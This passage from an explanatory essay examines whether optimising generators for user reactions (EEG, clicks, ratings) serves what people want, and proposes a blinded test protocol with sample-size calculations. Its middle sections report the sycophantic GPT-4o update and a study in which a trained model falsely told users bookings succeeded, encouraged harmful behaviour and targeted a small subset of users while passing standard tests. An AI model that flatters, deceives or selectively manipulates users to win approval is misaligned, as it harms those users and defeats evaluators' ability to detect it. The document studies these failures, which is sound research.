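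Decoders trained on the EEG predicted these grades better than chance for 28 of the 31 people. Among the faces that a participant had never selected, the voltage over the back of the head was higher for those popular with the whole group than for unpopular ones. A decoder could tell the two kinds apart for 13 of the 25 people who had rejected enough faces of each kind. Given one face of each kind, the decoders ranked the popular one higher about 60% of the time, averaged over all 25 people.

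Davis and colleagues conclude that EEG contains preference information that people don't report, and that this casts doubt on the reliability of clicks and ratings. Leiva and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, repeat the argument and propose using such signals to steer generative models.

The signal may instead measure arousal, attention or knowledge of what other people like. Davis and colleagues write that the cause is unclear, and that participants may have recognised a face as attractive but "not my type", or may have responded to a mismatch between their own taste and the group's. Because participants were looking for faces to count, a face that almost qualified could also have produced a P300, the response to task-relevant pictures. The decoders tended to rank older-looking faces lower, so apparent age may have helped them too.

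There may be no contradiction, because the EEG could be a finer measure of the same preference that the participant reported. Selecting a face is a yes-or-no answer, but rejected faces still range from nearly attractive to not attractive at all. Suppose a participant's liking has a correlation of 0.5 with the group's, and they select the 30% of faces they like most. Among the faces they reject, the group's favourites are still about half a standard deviation more attractive to them than the group's least favourites.

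Each explanation predicts something different:

| What the signal reflects | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A finer version of the person's own answer | The signal stops predicting popularity once people rate every face on a fine scale |
| Arousal or attention | The signal is just as strong for frightening or repellent pictures |
| Knowledge of group taste | The signal follows people's guesses about what others would choose, even when their own later choices differ |
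| A hidden preference | The signal predicts the person's own later choices better than their ratings and the group's taste do together |

The decisive test, described in the last row, needs a later choice with something at stake, such as which picture a participant takes home, because another rating could have the same faults as the first. A project described by RSM Discovery (2015), a business school's magazine, included parts of such a test. Researchers recorded EEG from 32 people as they watched 18 film trailers, asked for their preferences, and compared both measures with each person's eventual choice and with the behaviour of the wider population.

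The review *Neuroforecasting Aggregate Choice* reports early findings that brain activity averaged over a group may predict choices across a market, sometimes better than the group's behaviour does. The news site PsyPost describes research in which brain activity linked to emotional reactions predicted the choices of large groups, even when those groups had different backgrounds from the people tested. Activity in an area linked to more reflective and individual thinking did not consistently predict these choices.

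This supports the opposing reading at least as well as the idea of a hidden personal preference. It is useful to an advertiser, but Alice doesn't need to know the public's taste in streets. Until someone runs the decisive test, a search should follow her click rather than her EEG when the two conflict, and perhaps repeat the question.

### Generating videos to hold attention

Unlike Alice, a company may want the reaction for its own sake. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes 2025 remarks by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, on how this might work for video. TikTok can only choose from videos that people have already made, which Karpathy considers a very poor way to optimise. A video generator is a neural network, so a company could use gradient descent to adjust its output directly for engagement, pupil dilation or clicks on advertisements.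 Karpathy adds that improving the prompts without changing the network may be powerful enough.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. Clark and colleagues followed gradients through an image generator, and Meta trained a chatbot to receive more hearts. But only the generator fits Karpathy's description of the process as differentiable. The company would need a reward model to predict viewers' engagement, and would have to test videos on viewers to learn whether those that scored well also held attention. No measurements support the essay's forecast of videos 10 or 100 times as addictive as TikTok.

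Pupil dilation would be a poor objective by itself, because pupils also widen in dim light. A search that maximised it could increase dilation simply by making the videos darker.

The version without gradients should be taken seriously because a video platform can collect many more reactions than Alice can give. Someone who watches 30-second clips for three hours a day supplies 360 reactions daily without answering any questions. That is about 2,500 a week, or 50 times Alice's budget, and the small size of that budget is her main limitation. Viewing time is a noisy signal, and tastes drift within a week, but the platform can also combine reactions from millions of people to learn what most of them respond to.

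### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up buttons shows that a product can score well with its users and still go wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, making it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

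OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so this account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

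The tests before release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were close to what the new training signal rewarded. It could therefore confirm that people approved of the answers, but not that the answers were good for them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

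### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

A few months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on conversations that simulated users had rated positively or negatively. Other language models played the users.

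In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket but the booking tool returned an error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and they couldn't see what the tool had done. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage them.

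The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second task reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to steer people away from booking.

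The experiment used small models from 2024 and no real users, and the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable. It shows what training on approval can produce if some users reward harmful answers, but not how often real users reward them.

Gradient training changed the weights of both GPT-4o and Williams's models. Alice's search leaves the generator's weights alone, so the generator can't learn a new way to please her, but the search has the same objective as that training. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to emerge whatever the optimisation method, because the root cause is imperfect feedback, and a simpler method gave similar results in their preliminary experiments. If even a few of the generator's outputs please people more than they should, a search will tend to select them. With only 50 answers from Alice, it can't select them very strongly, which gives her some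 protection.

### What later studies found

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. It used a language model to flag conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

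Ratings were lower when people noticed the harm. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of this had approval rates well below average. But approval was above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A thumbs-up is therefore closer to an endorsed preference only if the person finds out what went wrong before rating. The study can't show that the risky content caused the higher ratings, since people chose which conversations to rate and nobody saw an alternative answer.

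The same paper includes a search without gradients. The researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, then picked the best using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the selected answer was disempowering. So selection doesn't make outputs manipulative by itself, and the result depends on what the selector rewards.

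People can approve of a result that doesn't benefit them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic answers made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet the same people rated those answers as better and were more willing to use them again.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. About 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

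The emails people wrote with its help were not detectably better or worse when a language model graded them. The sycophantic versions didn't earn significantly higher ratings than the ordinary model either. Maximising ratings would therefore have moved the model away from the accurate version, but this study gives no evidence that it would have made the model sycophantic.

Most sycophancy may arise before a model is trained on people's approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

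This weakens the common claim that human preferences make models sycophantic, and it means that a generator can contain flattering outputs before anyone starts to search it. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because the open models learned from prepared datasets, whereas OpenAI added ratings from its own users to a model already in service.

### A test protocol

Researchers could test whether a search gives people what they want by having each participant complete three searches with equal numbers of questions and images. In the real search, the participant's own reactions determine what comes next. In the random search, the system shows unrelated images and the participant keeps the best. In the sham search, the participant reacts as usual, but another person's reactions to the same images steer the system and select the final image. The searches should be on different days and in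 random order, since one search may affect the next.

Afterwards the participant compares the results without knowing which search produced them. Each part of the test rules out a different explanation:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Blind comparison of the first and final outputs, in random positions | An expectation that later images are better, or a habit of choosing one side |
| Random search with an equal budget | Improvement that comes only from seeing many images and keeping the best |
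| Sham arm with another person's reactions | Improvement that comes from widely shared taste, or that happens whoever reacts |
| Repeat test several days later | Passing moods, contrast with the previous pictures and boredom with one style |
| Fresh answers for the final estimate | Lucky errors in the answers that selected the winner |

Comparing the first and final images is the weakest control, although demonstrations often rely on it. If Alice looked at 50 random images and always recognised the best, her choice would beat the first image 98% of the time without any steering. Even with σ = 1 and a standard deviation of 2 points in the utilities, her choice would win more than 90% of the time. The comparison can show that a search failed, but a win gives almost no information about how the search succeeded.

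The other person in the sham arm should react live and have their own target in mind. Replaying old reactions would be easier, but it would amount to steering at random, so a real search could beat the sham one just by finding images that most people like. The study of personally attractive faces lacked this live test.

If the search used EEG or gaze, the fresh answers should be deliberate choices, because decoder errors that affected the search would also affect the test. Outside judges can help only when the target is a picture they can see. The 30 volunteers who judged MultiBO's final images could compare them with a known target, and such comparisons are a good way to check a system before people use it for memories. Only Alice, or perhaps a sister who grew up there, can judge the image of her street.

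Waiting a few days doesn't guarantee that a person will reflect on the result. If the search has convinced Alice that the street had cobbles, she will probably still believe it next week. She could write down what she remembers before the search starts and compare the final image with her notes, or look for an old photograph. The test should also give her facts she lacked when she reacted. For example, a user who approved of a false booking confirmation would withdraw that approval after learning there was no ticket.

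### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose the team wants to know whether people prefer the real search's result to the random search's. If there is no difference, the real result wins 50% of the comparisons. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 70%, and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The number of comparisons is approximately

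n = (1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.7. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, and the square roots measure how much a single comparison varies. This gives

n = (1.96·0.5 + 0.84·0.458)² / 0.2² = 1.365² / 0.04 ≈ 47.

With 47 comparisons, the real search has to win at least 31. Because wins come in whole numbers, the exact chance of detecting the difference is about 78%, and 49 comparisons raise it to 81%. Smaller effects take many more comparisons to detect, about 194 for a win rate of 60%.

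A 70% win rate is also modest. In the running example, with σ = 1, it corresponds to a gain of about 0.74 points on Alice's ten-point scale, if everyone gains equally. Win rates measure how reliably people notice a difference, so the team should also ask participants to score the images or say whether they would keep the result.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which in practice means 47 people making one comparison each. If Alice compared the same two images 47 times, she would mostly repeat the answer she remembered. If each person instead completes the test for five different targets, and one person's outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the team needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many comparisons, or 85 comparisons from 17 people.

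A convincing system should beat the random search, to show that steering adds something to picking favourites, and the sham search, to show that the person's own reactions matter. If its true win rate is 70% against each and the two outcomes are independent, testing about 61 people gives an 80% chance that it passes both tests. At 50 questions per search, each person would answer 150 questions across the three searches, which would take about half an hour at 11 seconds per question, plus the time to generate the images.

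Alice doesn't need a study of that size to decide about one picture. She can save the image she had before the search, the final image, and the best of as many random images as she saw during the search, then ask a friend to show her the three without labels a week later. She can keep the one she chooses, though her choice won't establish that the system works for other people.
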